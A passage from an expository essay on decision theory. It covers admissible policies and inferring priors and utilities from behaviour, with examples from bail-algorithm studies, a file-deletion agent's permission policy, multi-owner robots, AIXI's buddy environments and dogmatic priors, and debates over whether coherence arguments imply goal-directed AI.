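These judges may have underestimated the risk, or they may have knowingly released risky defendants because they strongly dislike jailing people. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore compared the algorithm with the judges in two ways, first holding the number of people jailed equal and then the number of missed court dates (which they call "crime"). If the algorithm released as many defendants as the judges did, there would be about 25% fewer missed court dates. If it allowed as many missed court dates, it would jail about 42% fewer people. Anyone who wants less jailing and fewer missed court dates would prefer either result to the judges' decisions, regardless of how they weigh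 the two.

These estimates depend on outcomes that nobody observed. The algorithm would release some defendants whom judges jailed, and we don't know whether they would have come to court. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated this from the outcomes of released defendants with similar records.

This can go wrong if judges see something that the records leave out. Jung, Feller and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, give the example of a defendant who seems responsible, and is therefore more likely both to be released and to come to court. Jailed defendants would then be riskier than their records suggest, and the estimates would make the algorithm look better than it is. They developed a way to check how much such hidden information could change an estimate. They also found, in artificial data modelled on real bail cases, that an algorithm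 can often rank defendants well by risk even when its risk estimates are wrong.

### Using the differences between judges

The missing outcomes matter only when the algorithm releases someone whom a judge jailed, because the records show whether the people judges released missed a court date.

Kleinberg and colleagues made use of this asymmetry. Some New York judges are more lenient than others, and among cases in the same courthouse, month and day of the week, it is close to random which judge hears a case. The researchers divided the judges into five groups by leniency. They started with the defendants whom the most lenient group had released, and used the algorithm to jail more of them in order of predicted risk. They then compared the results with those of the stricter judges. For the second most lenient group, they found:

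| Who chose the additional defendants to jail | Increase in jailing rate | Fall in missed court dates |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 6.6 percentage points | 9.9% |
| Algorithm, with equal jailing | 6.6 percentage points | 20.1% |
| Algorithm, with equal missed court dates | 2.8 percentage points | 9.9% |

The stricter judges could have reached their jailing rate by adding only people from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third of the additional people they jailed came from that group.

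This comparison doesn't require guessing what jailed defendants would have done if released, but it assumes that, among defendants with the same predicted risk, lenient judges are no better than stricter ones at identifying who is safe to release.

The algorithm could also be worse at something that neither number measures. Kleinberg and colleagues checked the most obvious possibilities and found that the algorithm could reduce missed court dates, jailing and racial disparities at the same time. It also reduced rearrests, including those for violent crimes. They warn against applying the same argument to sentencing, where judges also consider deterrence, retribution and remorse. Better predictions of reoffending would not necessarily lead to better sentences.

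### Could any utility function explain a judge's choices?

Comparing pooled decisions can't show which judges make mistakes. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2022) tests each judge separately by checking whether that judge's choices could be optimal under any utility function in a given class.

The utility function penalizes two errors, releasing someone who misses a court date and jailing someone who would have come. If the first penalty is three times the second, the judge should release a defendant whose risk p of missing court satisfies 3p < 1 − p, which means a risk below 25%. The threshold changes with the ratio of the penalties. The judge can have any private information about defendants, but the judge's beliefs must be accurate, meaning that on average they match risks consistent with the data.

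The researcher has to decide which characteristics can affect the costs. For example, the researcher might let the costs differ by race, because a judge may be biased, but not by whether the defendant has missed court dates before. Missed dates can then change the judge's estimate of the risk but not the threshold.

Under this assumption, a judge applies a single risk threshold to all defendants of the same race. If these defendants are sorted into types by their records, then in every type the average risk of those released must be at or below the threshold, and the average risk of those jailed must be at or above it. The judge fails the test if released defendants of one type miss court dates at a higher rate than jailed defendants of another type could possibly have done if released.

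We can put an upper limit on the share of jailed defendants who would have missed a court date by looking at more lenient judges. Suppose that a strict judge releases 60% of defendants with short records and 5% of those released miss a court date, which is 3% of all defendants with short records. A lenient judge releases 90% and 10% of those miss a court date, which is 9% of the total. Even if the 10% whom the lenient judge jailed would all have missed a court date, only 19% of defendants would miss one if everyone were released. The strict judge sees similar defendants, so the same limit applies. Since 3% of the strict judge's defendants were released and missed a court date, at most 19 − 3 = 16% were jailed and would have missed one. The strict judge jailed 40% of defendants, so at most 16/40 = 40% of those jailed would have missed a court date.

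Suppose that the strict judge also releases some defendants of the same race with long records, and 45% of them miss a court date. No threshold can be both at least 45% and at most 40%, so the judge fails the test. If the judge jailed 100 more of the defendants with long records and released 100 more of those with short records, at least five fewer defendants would miss a court date. The judge would also jail at least five fewer people who would have come to court. The swap is therefore better however bad each kind of error is, as long as each is equally bad for both types of defendant.

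Rambachan shows that some assumptions make the test useless. If every characteristic can affect how bad each kind of mistake is, each type of defendant can have its own threshold, and a judge with useful private information always passes. A judge also passes if we assume nothing about what jailed defendants would have done if released, because all of them might have missed a court date.

Using assumptions between these extremes, Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of the New York judges fail. These judges respond too little to the difference between defendants with very low and very high predicted risks. A judge can fail either because the judge makes mistakes or because the assumption about which characteristics affect the costs is wrong, so Rambachan tried several such assumptions.

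Rambachan also estimated the effect of replacing the judges who failed with an algorithm, scoring each policy by a weighted average of the jailing rate and the rate of missed court dates. When the algorithm replaced only their decisions about defendants with very low or very high predicted risks, the results were at least as good as the judges' for every weighting, and up to 20% better. When it replaced all their decisions, the results ranged from better to as much as 25% worse, depending on the weights. These are worst-case estimates over the possible values of the missing outcomes. Someone who doesn't know the right weights can therefore recommend partial automation but not full automation.

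### What replaced the utility function

None of these studies needed an exact utility function, but each had to assume something about what people value and about the data:

| Study | Left open | Assumed about values | Assumed about the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nilforoshan and colleagues | The weight on diversity | Everyone ranks applicants within a group in the same order | The make-up of the applicant pool is known |
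| Kleinberg and colleagues | The trade-off between jailing and missed court dates | The trade-off is the same for all defendants | Jailed defendants resemble released ones with similar records, or lenient judges have no better private information |
| Rambachan | The costs of both mistakes, which can vary by judge and by some characteristics | Other characteristics don't affect the costs | Cases reach judges almost at random |

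Rambachan points out that Kleinberg and colleagues had to also assume that all judges have the same utility function and equally good private information to infer mistakes from pooled decisions. Rambachan's test allows both to differ between judges.

In each study, we can improve a dominated policy by swapping two people whom every utility function in the class ranks in the same order. A broader class allows fewer such swaps. If the costs can vary by race, a swap between defendants of different races may reduce utility under some of the functions. If the costs can vary with every characteristic of the defendant, no swap between different types of defendant is sure to improve the policy.

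An evaluator could look for similar swaps in the records of the file-deletion agent. Suppose the agent ran one command without asking and asked about another that was less likely to be harmful. If the losses are the same for both commands, it should have asked about the first and run the second, whatever the loss from asking.

### Later evidence

Later research bears on these assumptions, especially those about which characteristics affect a judge's utility and what judges know. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) used the near-random assignment of judges to separate differences in release rates from differences in risk. It attributes two thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City to the disparate impact of judges' decisions. This finding supports letting a judge's utility depend on race, but it doesn't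 prove that it does, because the measure also includes disparities that come from mistaken beliefs.

Age may matter as well. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined about 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. Simple rules could reproduce most of each magistrate's decisions, but the rules differed between magistrates. On similar cases, magistrates agreed with their own earlier decisions 76% of the time and with each other only about 55% of the time. Two magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. If one of the two is deliberately lenient towards young people, a test that doesn't let age affect the costs could fail that magistrate for a preference rather than a mistake.

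The Texas study compares decisions but not their outcomes, so we can't use it to determine whether either of these magistrates follows a dominated policy. Both policies could be undominated and differ only in their thresholds. The researchers also examined a sample of the decisions that no simple rule explained. Every decision in the sample involved errors in the records, charges from outside the county, or details that the magistrate mentioned but that were missing from the data. Some of what looks arbitrary in court data may therefore reflect information that only the judge had.

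Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research on algorithms in criminal courts and find mixed results in comparisons between algorithms and human judgement. The judge usually makes the decision after seeing the algorithm's advice, and often overrides it. The advice has had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. A judge with an algorithm's advice therefore follows a different policy from either the judge or the algorithm alone, and an audit has to estimate that policy's results separately.

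Judges' overrides could improve on the algorithm if judges have useful private information, or they could bring back the mistakes the algorithm was meant to correct. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) developed a method for measuring how overrides affect accuracy when some outcomes are missing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that there is still little evidence about when overrides help.

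## Reading beliefs and weights back from a policy that passes

A policy that passes Wald's test is Bayes-optimal for at least one prior, and an evaluator can work out which priors those are and compare them with data. This is useful because so many policies pass. In the file-deletion example, an agent that runs every command passes and so does one that stops every command, although no single estimate of how many commands are harmful could justify both.

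### From risk vectors to an interval

Let h be the chance that a command is harmful. The policy (proceed, ask) runs cleared commands and asks a human about flagged ones. Its risk is 0.5 on safe commands and 24 on harmful ones. Its neighbours on the boundary of the achievable set are (proceed, proceed), with risks of 0 and 100, and (ask, ask), with a risk of 5 on both.

Switching from (proceed, proceed) to (proceed, ask) adds 0.5 to the risk on safe commands and takes 76 off the risk on harmful ones. This lowers the average risk if

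76h > 0.5(1 − h), or h > 0.5/76.5 ≈ 0.65%.

Switching again, to (ask, ask), adds another 4.5 and takes off another 19. It is better not to do so if

19h < 4.5(1 − h), or h < 4.5/23.5 ≈ 19.1%.

We can ignore the policies further along the boundary. For each unit of extra risk on safe commands, the successive steps towards caution save 152, 4.2, 2.7 and 0.07 on harmful ones, so if one step isn't worth taking, the later ones aren't either. The same calculation for each neighbouring pair gives:

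| Policy | Best when the share of harmful commands is |
|---|---|
| (proceed, proceed) | below 0.65% |
| (proceed, ask) | 0.65% to 19.1% |
| (ask, ask) | 19.1% to 27.3% |
| (ask, stop) | 27.3% to 93.1% |
| (stop, stop) | above 93.1% |

The bounds for (proceed, ask) also follow from looking at one command at a time. Asking has a loss of 5 and running a harmful command has a loss of 100, so asking is better than running when the chance of harm is above 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. A flag multiplies the odds of harm by 8 and a clear result divides them by 4.5. The odds before the check must therefore be above 1/152, so that a flag raises them above the threshold, and below 4.5/19, so that a clear result lowers them below it. If the check gave no information, both bounds would equal the 5% threshold.

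We can infer more from a mixed policy. The policy that asks about every flagged command and one in three cleared ones is optimal only if h is exactly 4.5/23.5, or about 19.1%. If h were 19.0%, it would be better to ask about none of the cleared commands, and if it were 19.3%, to ask about all of them.

### Comparing the interval with a measured rate

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 3% of the coding agent's permission requests. If 3% of commands are harmful, (proceed, ask) has the lowest average risk, about 1.2, compared with 5 for (ask, ask). An operator who runs (ask, ask) would have to justify expecting harmful commands to be at least six times as common.

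The 3% only roughly approximates the share of harmful commands, because users can reject harmless commands they don't want, and Anthropic suspects that many approve requests by reflex. But (proceed, ask) would still be the best policy if the true share were four times lower or six times higher.

The prior is harder to recover when the unknown is itself a rate. Skibinsky and Rukhin (1989), in *Admissible Estimators of Binomial Probability and the Inverse Bayes Rule Map*, found formulas for this case, with squared error as the loss. Suppose a forecaster sees one command and then estimates the share of harmful commands, answering a if the command was safe and b if it was harmful. The mean of the forecaster's prior must be

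a/(1 − b + a).

If a forecaster estimates a success rate at 10% after seeing one failure and at 40% after seeing one success, those answers imply a prior mean of 1/7, or about 14%. They also determine the prior's variance, but infinitely many priors have that mean and variance. A forecaster who gives the same answer in both cases must have been certain of that rate beforehand.

Longer records impose more conditions. Skibinsky and Rukhin work out which estimators have a prior when there are three observations, and small changes in the estimates can make the difference:

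| Estimate after 0, 1, 2 and 3 harmful commands | Priors that justify it |
|---|---|
| 1/5, 1/3, 2/3, 4/5 | Infinitely many |
| 2/9, 1/3, 2/3, 7/9 | One, with even odds on rates of about 21% and 79% |
| 1/4, 1/3, 2/3, 3/4 | None |

The last estimator is inadmissible, even though it rises with the number of harmful commands and treats safe and harmful ones symmetrically. The jump from 1/3 to 2/3 makes sense only if the rate is probably well away from one half, and in that case three safe commands in a row should bring the estimate down to 2/9 or lower.

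### Unlikely and terrible, or likely and mild

If all the losses on harmful commands are multiplied by ten, running one has a loss of 1,000 and asking about one has a loss of 50. The same policies are admissible, but the interval for (proceed, ask) moves to between 0.5/760.5 and 4.5/194.5, or about 0.07% to 2.3%. The 3% figure is now outside the interval, and at 3% (ask, ask) has a lower average risk than (proceed, ask), 6.4 compared with 7.7.

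An agent that follows (proceed, ask) could therefore be treating harmful commands as fairly common and moderately bad, or as rare and very bad. Its choices are the same in both cases. In general, if the prior gives state i a probability πᵢ and a policy's risk there is Rᵢ, then for any positive numbers kᵢ

Σᵢ πᵢRᵢ = Σᵢ (πᵢ/kᵢ)(kᵢRᵢ).

If we multiply the losses in each state i by a positive number kᵢ, divide that state's probability by kᵢ, and rescale the probabilities to add up to one, the ranking of policies doesn't change. We can therefore infer only the product of probability and loss from behaviour. In the bail study, Rambachan assumed that judges' beliefs were accurate, which left only the losses to infer.

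This is a case of *state-dependent utility*, where the value of an outcome depends on the state in which it occurs. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane illustrated the difficulty in 1990 with dollars and yen. In a simplified version, a dollar will be worth either 100 or 150 yen tomorrow, and someone is indifferent between a bet that pays a dollar in the first case and a bet that pays a dollar in the second. If a dollar is equally valuable to them in both cases, they must think the two cases equally likely. An observer who assumes instead that a yen is equally valuable in both cases would infer that they give the first case a probability of 60%, because a dollar is worth fewer yen in that case. Herman Rubin had shown more generally in 1987 that a weak set of axioms for rational choice leads to a prior and a utility function but provides no way to separate them.

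Asking the agent for its forecast doesn't necessarily help. Suppose we score its stated probability p by squared error, but it cares k times as much about its score when the command is harmful. Its best answer is then

p = kh/(kh + 1 − h).

With k = 10, an agent that believes 0.3% of commands are harmful would report about 3%.

Choices that affect which state occurs are more informative. If an agent follows (proceed, ask), turning a harmful command into a safe one reduces the loss by 23.5 under the original losses and 239.5 under the larger ones. The agent with the larger losses should therefore accept about ten times as much delay to safe work to prevent one harmful command. This comparison would also reveal a constant added to all the losses in one state, which does not affect dominance.

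The difference between the two descriptions matters when correcting the agent. Better statistics can fix a mistaken belief about how common harmful commands are, but not a mistaken view of how bad they are. A patient may likewise want a doctor's estimate of the chance of a complication but not the doctor's view of how bad it would be to live with. *Realism and representations in decision theory* defends this kind of distinction. It argues that two representations of an agent can determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent, and gives state-dependent utility as one example.

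### Averaging priors instead of policies

A prior ranks all policies, including those nobody has proposed. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Pareto Optimal Models*, use this to combine the advice of experts who each recommend an admissible policy.

Suppose one expert recommends (proceed, proceed) and another recommends (stop, stop). Tossing a coin to choose between these policies gives risks of 10 and 50, and (ask, ask) dominates that. Averaging the experts' priors instead leads to an admissible policy. The first expert's prior is below 0.65% and the second's is above 93.1%, so the average is between 46.6% and 50.3%, and the best policy for any prior in that range is (ask, stop).

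Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi also study how to combine experts consistently. They require that if two separate groups of experts both rank one policy above another, the combined group does too. The only methods that meet this requirement average the experts' priors using a fixed weight for each expert, possibly after excluding all but the highest-ranked experts.

### People in place of states

Harsanyi's theorem about group decisions uses a similar requirement. Suppose everyone in a group has the same beliefs, and the group's choices satisfy the axioms of expected utility and respect unanimous preferences. Then the group maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The complete class theorem gives nearly the same result if we replace states with people, so we can infer the weights from a choice in the same way that we infer a prior.

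*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes a robot that divides a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob. Each owner gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. If the robot gives Alice's utility a weight of r and Bob's a weight of 1 − r, the weighted sum is 30r for giving Alice the whole cake, 20 for giving each of them half, and 30(1 − r) for giving Bob the whole cake. If the robot maximizes this sum and splits the cake, r must be between 1/3 and 2/3.

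These weights have the same ambiguity as priors. If we multiply Bob's utilities by ten, we have to divide his weight relative to Alice's by ten to justify the same choices. Equal weights therefore mean equal treatment only if we can measure both people's utilities on a common scale.

### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's result requires people to share the same beliefs. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) proved that if people disagree about what an agent will observe, an undominated policy generally has to change the weight it gives each person as the observations come in.

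Suppose Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always shares the cake, each of them expects a utility of 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both would therefore choose the second policy before seeing the cake.

No fixed weights lead to this policy. If r is below 1/3, Bob always gets the whole cake. If r is between 1/3 and 2/3, they always share. At exactly 1/3, sharing and giving Bob the whole cake score equally, so the robot could choose between them based on the colour, but Alice would expect at most 20. Likewise, Bob would expect at most 20 when r is 2/3 or more.

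Critch's rule multiplies each person's starting weight by the probability they gave to what the robot has observed. If Alice and Bob each start with a weight of 1/2 and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 1/2 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 1/2 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now has 90% of the total weight, which is above 2/3, so she gets the cake. In longer problems, the robot keeps updating the weights this way and uses each person's own beliefs to estimate how much an action will benefit that person.

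The rule has the same form as Bayes' theorem because the proof treats the weights as probabilities. In the proof, an imaginary coin toss with these probabilities decides whether the world works as Alice believes and her utility counts, or as Bob believes and his counts. A policy is undominated for Alice and Bob if it is optimal in this imaginary world, where each observation is evidence about how the coin landed. When the two have the same beliefs, observations provide no evidence about the coin, so the weights stay fixed and Harsanyi's rule follows.

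Small disagreements can add up. If Alice is only 60% sure of red and Bob only 60% sure of green, a red cake raises Alice's weight to 0.6, and they still share. But suppose the robot first sees two independent lights, and Alice is 60% sure that each will be red while Bob is 60% sure that each will be green. If both are red, Alice's weight becomes 0.6²/0.4² = 2.25 times Bob's. She gets the whole cake because her weight is more than twice his.

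Both people expect to gain from the bet over the cake's colour, but they can't both be right. If red and green are equally likely, each gets 15 on average from the bet, compared with 20 from sharing. Sharing is better for both whenever the chance of red is between 1/3 and 2/3, so an outsider this unsure of the colour would say that sharing dominates the bet. Whether the robot should settle such bets depends on whether it should respect beliefs of its owners that its designer thinks are wrong.

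Critch assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Alice knew that Bob had already seen the cake, she should change her mind instead of betting. People may also misreport their beliefs to gain influence. Critch and Russell note that the arrangement works only if the owners are willing to keep to it after the bets are settled. abramdemski compares the result to a government in which people bet their votes, and finds it rather harsh. He adds in the comments that someone who has lost all influence has no reason to cooperate.

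### Whether the weights produced the choice

Jessica Taylor (jessicata) pointed out that weights can rationalise a choice without having produced it. Her example was Nash bargaining, in which the agreement maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would get if the talks failed.

Suppose Alice's fallback is worth 0, Bob's is worth 24, and the robot can randomise. The Nash agreement is to share the cake with probability 0.3 and otherwise give it all to Bob. Alice expects 6 and Bob expects 27, so the product of their gains is 6 × 3 = 18, the highest possible. The only weights that make this agreement optimal are 1/3 for Alice and 2/3 for Bob. But under them, every mixture of sharing the cake and giving it all to Bob has the same weighted sum, 20. If Bob's fallback drops to 22, the chance of sharing rises to 0.4 while the weights stay the same. The fallbacks determined the agreement,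 and we could not have predicted it from the weights.

Critch lists this as a limitation of his theorem, since the weights may pick out only a flat stretch of the boundary. Another commenter, cousin_it, pointed out that a merged agent can reach any point on such a stretch by choosing randomly between different weighted sums. In this example, it would use a weight for Alice just above 1/3 with probability 0.3 and one just below 1/3 otherwise. But the bargaining would still have to determine the 0.3.

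Taylor added that her objection also applies to Bayesianism. abramdemski replied, "I basically agree with this criticism," and wondered what alternative to Bayesian decision theory the analogy with bargaining might suggest. One idea in the comments was that agents with different notions of fairness sometimes have good reason to turn down a change that would benefit everyone, so that others can't exploit them.

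The objection is especially serious because an evaluator with enough freedom in describing the states can find a prior that justifies any policy. The evaluator can give an implied prior more content by using it to predict what the agent will do in a new set-up. Suppose the company installs a better check, which flags 99% of harmful commands and 0.1% of safe ones, and tells the agent these rates. A flag now multiplies the odds of harm by 990. If the agent followed (proceed, ask) before because it believed that between 0.65% and 19.1% of commands were harmful, it should now stop flagged commands, because asking about them is better only if fewer than 0.3% of all commands are harmful.

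An agent with a fixed habit of asking about flagged commands would keep asking, and no single prior can justify its behaviour with both checks. Changing the stakes on harmful commands doesn't help, because it multiplies the odds in both intervals by the same factor. The agent's policy across both checks is also dominated. If each check handles half of the commands, the agent could lower its risk in both states by stopping everything the new check flags and running, without asking, one in twenty of the commands the old check flags.

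## When every policy passes

An agent that runs every command passes Wald's test in the file-deletion example, and so does an estimator that answers 7 regardless of the data. The test is still somewhat informative in these problems because it rejects other policies. With a longer or finer list of states, it can end up rejecting no policies, in which case the evaluator learns nothing from a pass.

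One change is enough to do this to the file-deletion example. Suppose the evaluator distrusts the error rates of the automatic check and lists every combination of facts as its own state, so that each state determines what the agent observes. These are the losses of the sensible policy (proceed, stop) and the backwards policy (stop, proceed):

| State | (proceed, stop) | (stop, proceed) |
|---|---|---|
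| Safe and cleared | 0 | 20 |
| Safe and flagged | 20 | 0 |
| Harmful and cleared | 100 | 0 |
| Harmful and flagged | 0 | 100 |

Neither policy dominates the other, and all nine pure policies now pass. Cleared commands and flagged commands are now two separate problems, and proceeding, asking and stopping are all admissible in each. The backwards policies failed earlier only because the check flags harmful commands more often than safe ones, and the new list omits that fact.

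An evaluator can notice the problem when no policy on the list fails. Deleting states one at a time and repeating the test can then help show why. Without "safe and flagged", (stop, stop) dominates the backwards policy, (stop, proceed), so the backwards policy passes only because a flagged command might be safe. Flagged commands sometimes are safe, so that state has to stay in the test. The evaluator still needs to judge how strongly a flag indicates harm.

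### All computable environments

The most extreme case comes from the theory of AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It assumes only that some computer program could simulate its environment. Its prior gives every such environment a positive weight, roughly 2 to the power −K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment. AIXI then picks the actions with the highest expected total reward, counting later rewards for less. No computer can run it exactly, but *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence.

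An environment here is a state in Wald's sense, since it fixes how the world would respond to any sequence of actions. A policy's *value* in an environment is its expected total reward, which is risk with the sign reversed. Researchers in this field call an admissible policy *Pareto optimal*.

Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) that AIXI is Pareto optimal. The proof is the familiar one for full-support priors. Hutter regarded Pareto optimality as necessary for an optimal agent, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still lists it among AIXI's good properties.

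Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. This includes AIXI, but also a policy that never does anything useful.

Their proof starts by supposing that some rival dominates a given policy. The rival has a higher value in at least one environment, so the two policies must act differently at some point. They take the shortest history of actions, observations and rewards that both policies could produce and after which the policies act differently and the rival does better. They then construct an environment that replays the observations and rewards of this history regardless of what the agent does. After that, every reward is 1 if the agent's next action is the one the original policy would take, and 0 otherwise.

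The original policy has a higher value than the rival in this environment, so the rival doesn't dominate it. The difference in value is the total weight of the rewards after the split, which is positive because otherwise the rival could not have gained anything after the split.

Leike and Hutter call these constructions "buddy environments". A buddy is computable even if the policy isn't, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extended the theorem to policies that randomise. The buddy then rewards an action that the policy takes with higher probability than the rival does.

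### Two buttons

We can see the buddies at work in a problem with two buttons, left and right. The agent presses one button on each of two days. Each press pays 1 or 0, and the agent sees the first payment before it presses again. A pure policy specifies the first press, the second press after a payment, and the second press after no payment, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of them. Here are six environments and the total pay of two policies:

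| Environment | Always left | Left, then switch if unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Pays on both days if the first press is left, otherwise never | 2 | 2 |
| Pays on both days if the first press is right, otherwise never | 0 | 0 |
| Pays nothing on day 1 and only for left on day 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Pays nothing on day 1 and only for right on day 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Pays for either button on day 1 and only for left on day 2 | 2 | 2 |
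| Pays for either button on day 1 and only for right on day 2 | 1 | 1 |

Both columns add up to 6, and so would the column for any other policy. A policy that earns more than another in one environment therefore earns less in a different one, so all eight policies and their mixtures pass.

Extending the list cannot make "always left" fail. It earns as much as possible in the three environments that favour left, and any policy that departs from it at any point earns less in at least one of them.

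An evaluator can also use the table to report what a policy's pass depends on. The switching policy does not dominate "always left" only because of one environment, in which left pays nothing on day 1 and starts paying on day 2. "Passes, but only if a button that paid nothing may start to pay" is a more useful verdict than "passes", because someone who knows the buttons can judge whether that is plausible.

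### Dogmatic priors

Leike and Hutter show that Bayesian reasoning need not set a higher bar than Wald's test. For any computable policy and any small number ε, they construct a prior that gives every computable environment a positive weight and makes that policy's next action the only optimal one. This holds as long as the policy can still expect more than a fraction ε of the maximum reward.

The construction adds one extra environment to an ordinary prior of AIXI's kind. The extra environment behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts until the agent first deviates from the chosen policy, and every reward after that is 0. The extra environment gets 1/(1 + ε) of the total weight and the ordinary prior gets the rest. For ε = 0.01, that is about 99% and 1%.

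An agent that follows the policy gets the same observations either way, so no evidence changes these shares. If it deviates, it expects a 99% chance of no reward and otherwise a reward of at most 1, so the expected value of deviating is at most 0.01/1.01 ≈ 0.0099. The expected value of following the policy is the same as under the ordinary prior, which is more than 0.01 by assumption. Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior* because the threat of punishment makes the agent conform to an arbitrary doctrine.

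AIXI with such a prior can perform very badly. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each correctly predicted bit. A policy that gets only every third bit right earns an average of 1/3, while random guessing would earn 1/2, yet a dogmatic AIXI would stick to the worse policy. An agent that cares only about its next reward does succeed at prediction, because the prospect of losing later rewards doesn't affect its choices.

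An agent can have this problem and still forecast well. Leike explains that a Bayesian agent learns to predict the results of its own policy correctly, but not necessarily the results of actions it never takes. An evaluator who infers the prior behind a policy should therefore check what it implies about those untaken actions. If nearly all the prior's weight is on a punishment that nobody has observed, the agent's record contains no evidence for or against it. The evaluator has to make the agent deviate in a safe copy of the environment and see what happens.

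### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

The choice of utility function can also let every policy pass. In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that we can describe any behaviour as maximising expected utility if utility can depend on the whole history of what the agent did and saw. Such a function could give the agent one unit of utility for every step at which it follows its actual policy, and none from the first deviation onwards. No other policy can score higher in any environment. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches.

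If a utility class contains such a function for every policy, no policy can dominate another over the class. Buddy environments use a similar trick, in which the rewards are part of the environment. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to utility functions of whole histories, partly because people who want to align an AI system may need to specify its utility function themselves.

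Shah argued against the idea that theorems about rational choice show that advanced AI will pursue goals in a dangerous way. If every behaviour fits some utility function, learning that an agent maximises one doesn't tell us which behaviour to expect. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo broadly agreed with Shah but thought the issue was more complex.

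Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, objected that an argument can make a behaviour more or less likely without ruling anything out, and that rationality constrains behaviour in combination with what an agent actually wants. Her example is an assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. An observer can always invent a taste for that exact sequence of purchases. But if the assistant wants a good membership and more money, it is paying an extra dollar for classes it can't attend, and it has a reason to change.

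Grace's second objection is right, but it requires information that the policy doesn't contain. An evaluator who sees only the purchases cannot tell a peculiar taste from a mistake, but knowing what the customer wants would let them reject the sequence, because the $5 membership gives the same evening access for less. Grace accepts that arguments of this kind may not apply to a system that has nothing like preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways.

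Other critics point out that developers train AI systems on the results they achieve, which favours systems that care about results. This is a good reason to doubt that a capable agent merely wants to twitch. But it is a claim about how people build AI, and Shah's point was that it doesn't follow from the theorems alone.

### Restricting the list

The obvious fix is to exclude the environments that keep bad policies admissible. Suppose each of the two buttons either pays on both days or never pays. Then there are four possible environments: both buttons pay, only left pays, only right pays, or neither pays. "Always left" earns 2, 2, 0 and 0 in these environments. Starting with left and switching only if the first press doesn't pay earns 2, 2, 1 and 0, so it dominates "always left". Of the eight policies, only this one and the matching policy that starts with right remain admissible.

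This repair assumes that the buttons' payments never change, which amounts to giving probability zero to every environment in which they do. If each button instead pays with some fixed chance, "always left" passes again, because switching after one unlucky press is a mistake when left usually pays and right never does. Genewein and colleagues likewise warn that narrowing the set of environments AIXI considers means adding strong assumptions.

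Limiting the size of the environments doesn't help, because a buddy needs only finitely many internal states. Excluding *traps*, mistakes an agent can't recover from, helps more. Hutter showed that if an agent can always get from any state to any other, and always observes which state it is in, a Bayesian agent's average reward approaches the best possible. Leike adds that if future rewards are discounted, the agent has to look further and further ahead as time passes, or a dogmatic prior can still keep it from exploring.

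The assumption that there are no traps is a poor fit for an agent that deletes files. Without it, Leike finds only one criterion that still distinguishes between policies and doesn't depend on a prior, which is that the agent's value approaches the best possible in the long run. Meeting this criterion offers little assurance, because an agent can do so by falling into a trap, where the best possible value may be close to zero. The agent may also have to explore by taking actions it has good reason to think are disastrous.

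We could instead keep all the environments and pass a policy only if it is optimal for some reasonable prior. With the six environments in the table, "always left" is optimal exactly when each environment that favours left is at least as probable as the matching one that favours right. Someone can therefore reject this policy if they think a left button that has given no reward is less likely to start giving one than the right button is. This requires only a modest judgement about probabilities, but Wald's test was supposed to avoid such judgements.

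For AIXI, the corresponding hope is to find a natural programming language for measuring program length, since the prior depends on that choice. Leike and Hutter call the languages behind dogmatic priors unnatural but know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. One proposal is to require that the chosen language and a standard one can each run the other's programs with little extra code. A dogmatic language with ε = 0.01 needs at most 7 extra bits to run the standard language's programs. The extra code the standard language needs to run the dogmatic language's programs grows with the length of the policy's own program, so the rule is least effective against simple policies such as "do nothing". The rule also requires someone to choose the standard language.

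Restricting the utilities calls for a judgement about values. An evaluator could require utility to depend only on results, such as which files survive and how much time people lose. This would exclude the utility function that rewards the robot for twitching. It would also exclude the preferences of an owner who wants the agent to ask before deleting anything, even when deleting without asking would do no harm. The admissions audit similarly excluded the preferences of people who value a fairness rule for its own sake.

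### Weighing gains against losses

A buddy environment can keep a policy Pareto optimal because of a tiny advantage in one far-fetched case, even if a rival does much better everywhere else. Hutter proposed a stricter standard, *balanced Pareto optimality*, that accounts for the size of gains and losses. Each environment gets a positive weight, and a policy meets the standard if no rival's total weighted gains over it exceed that rival's total weighted losses.

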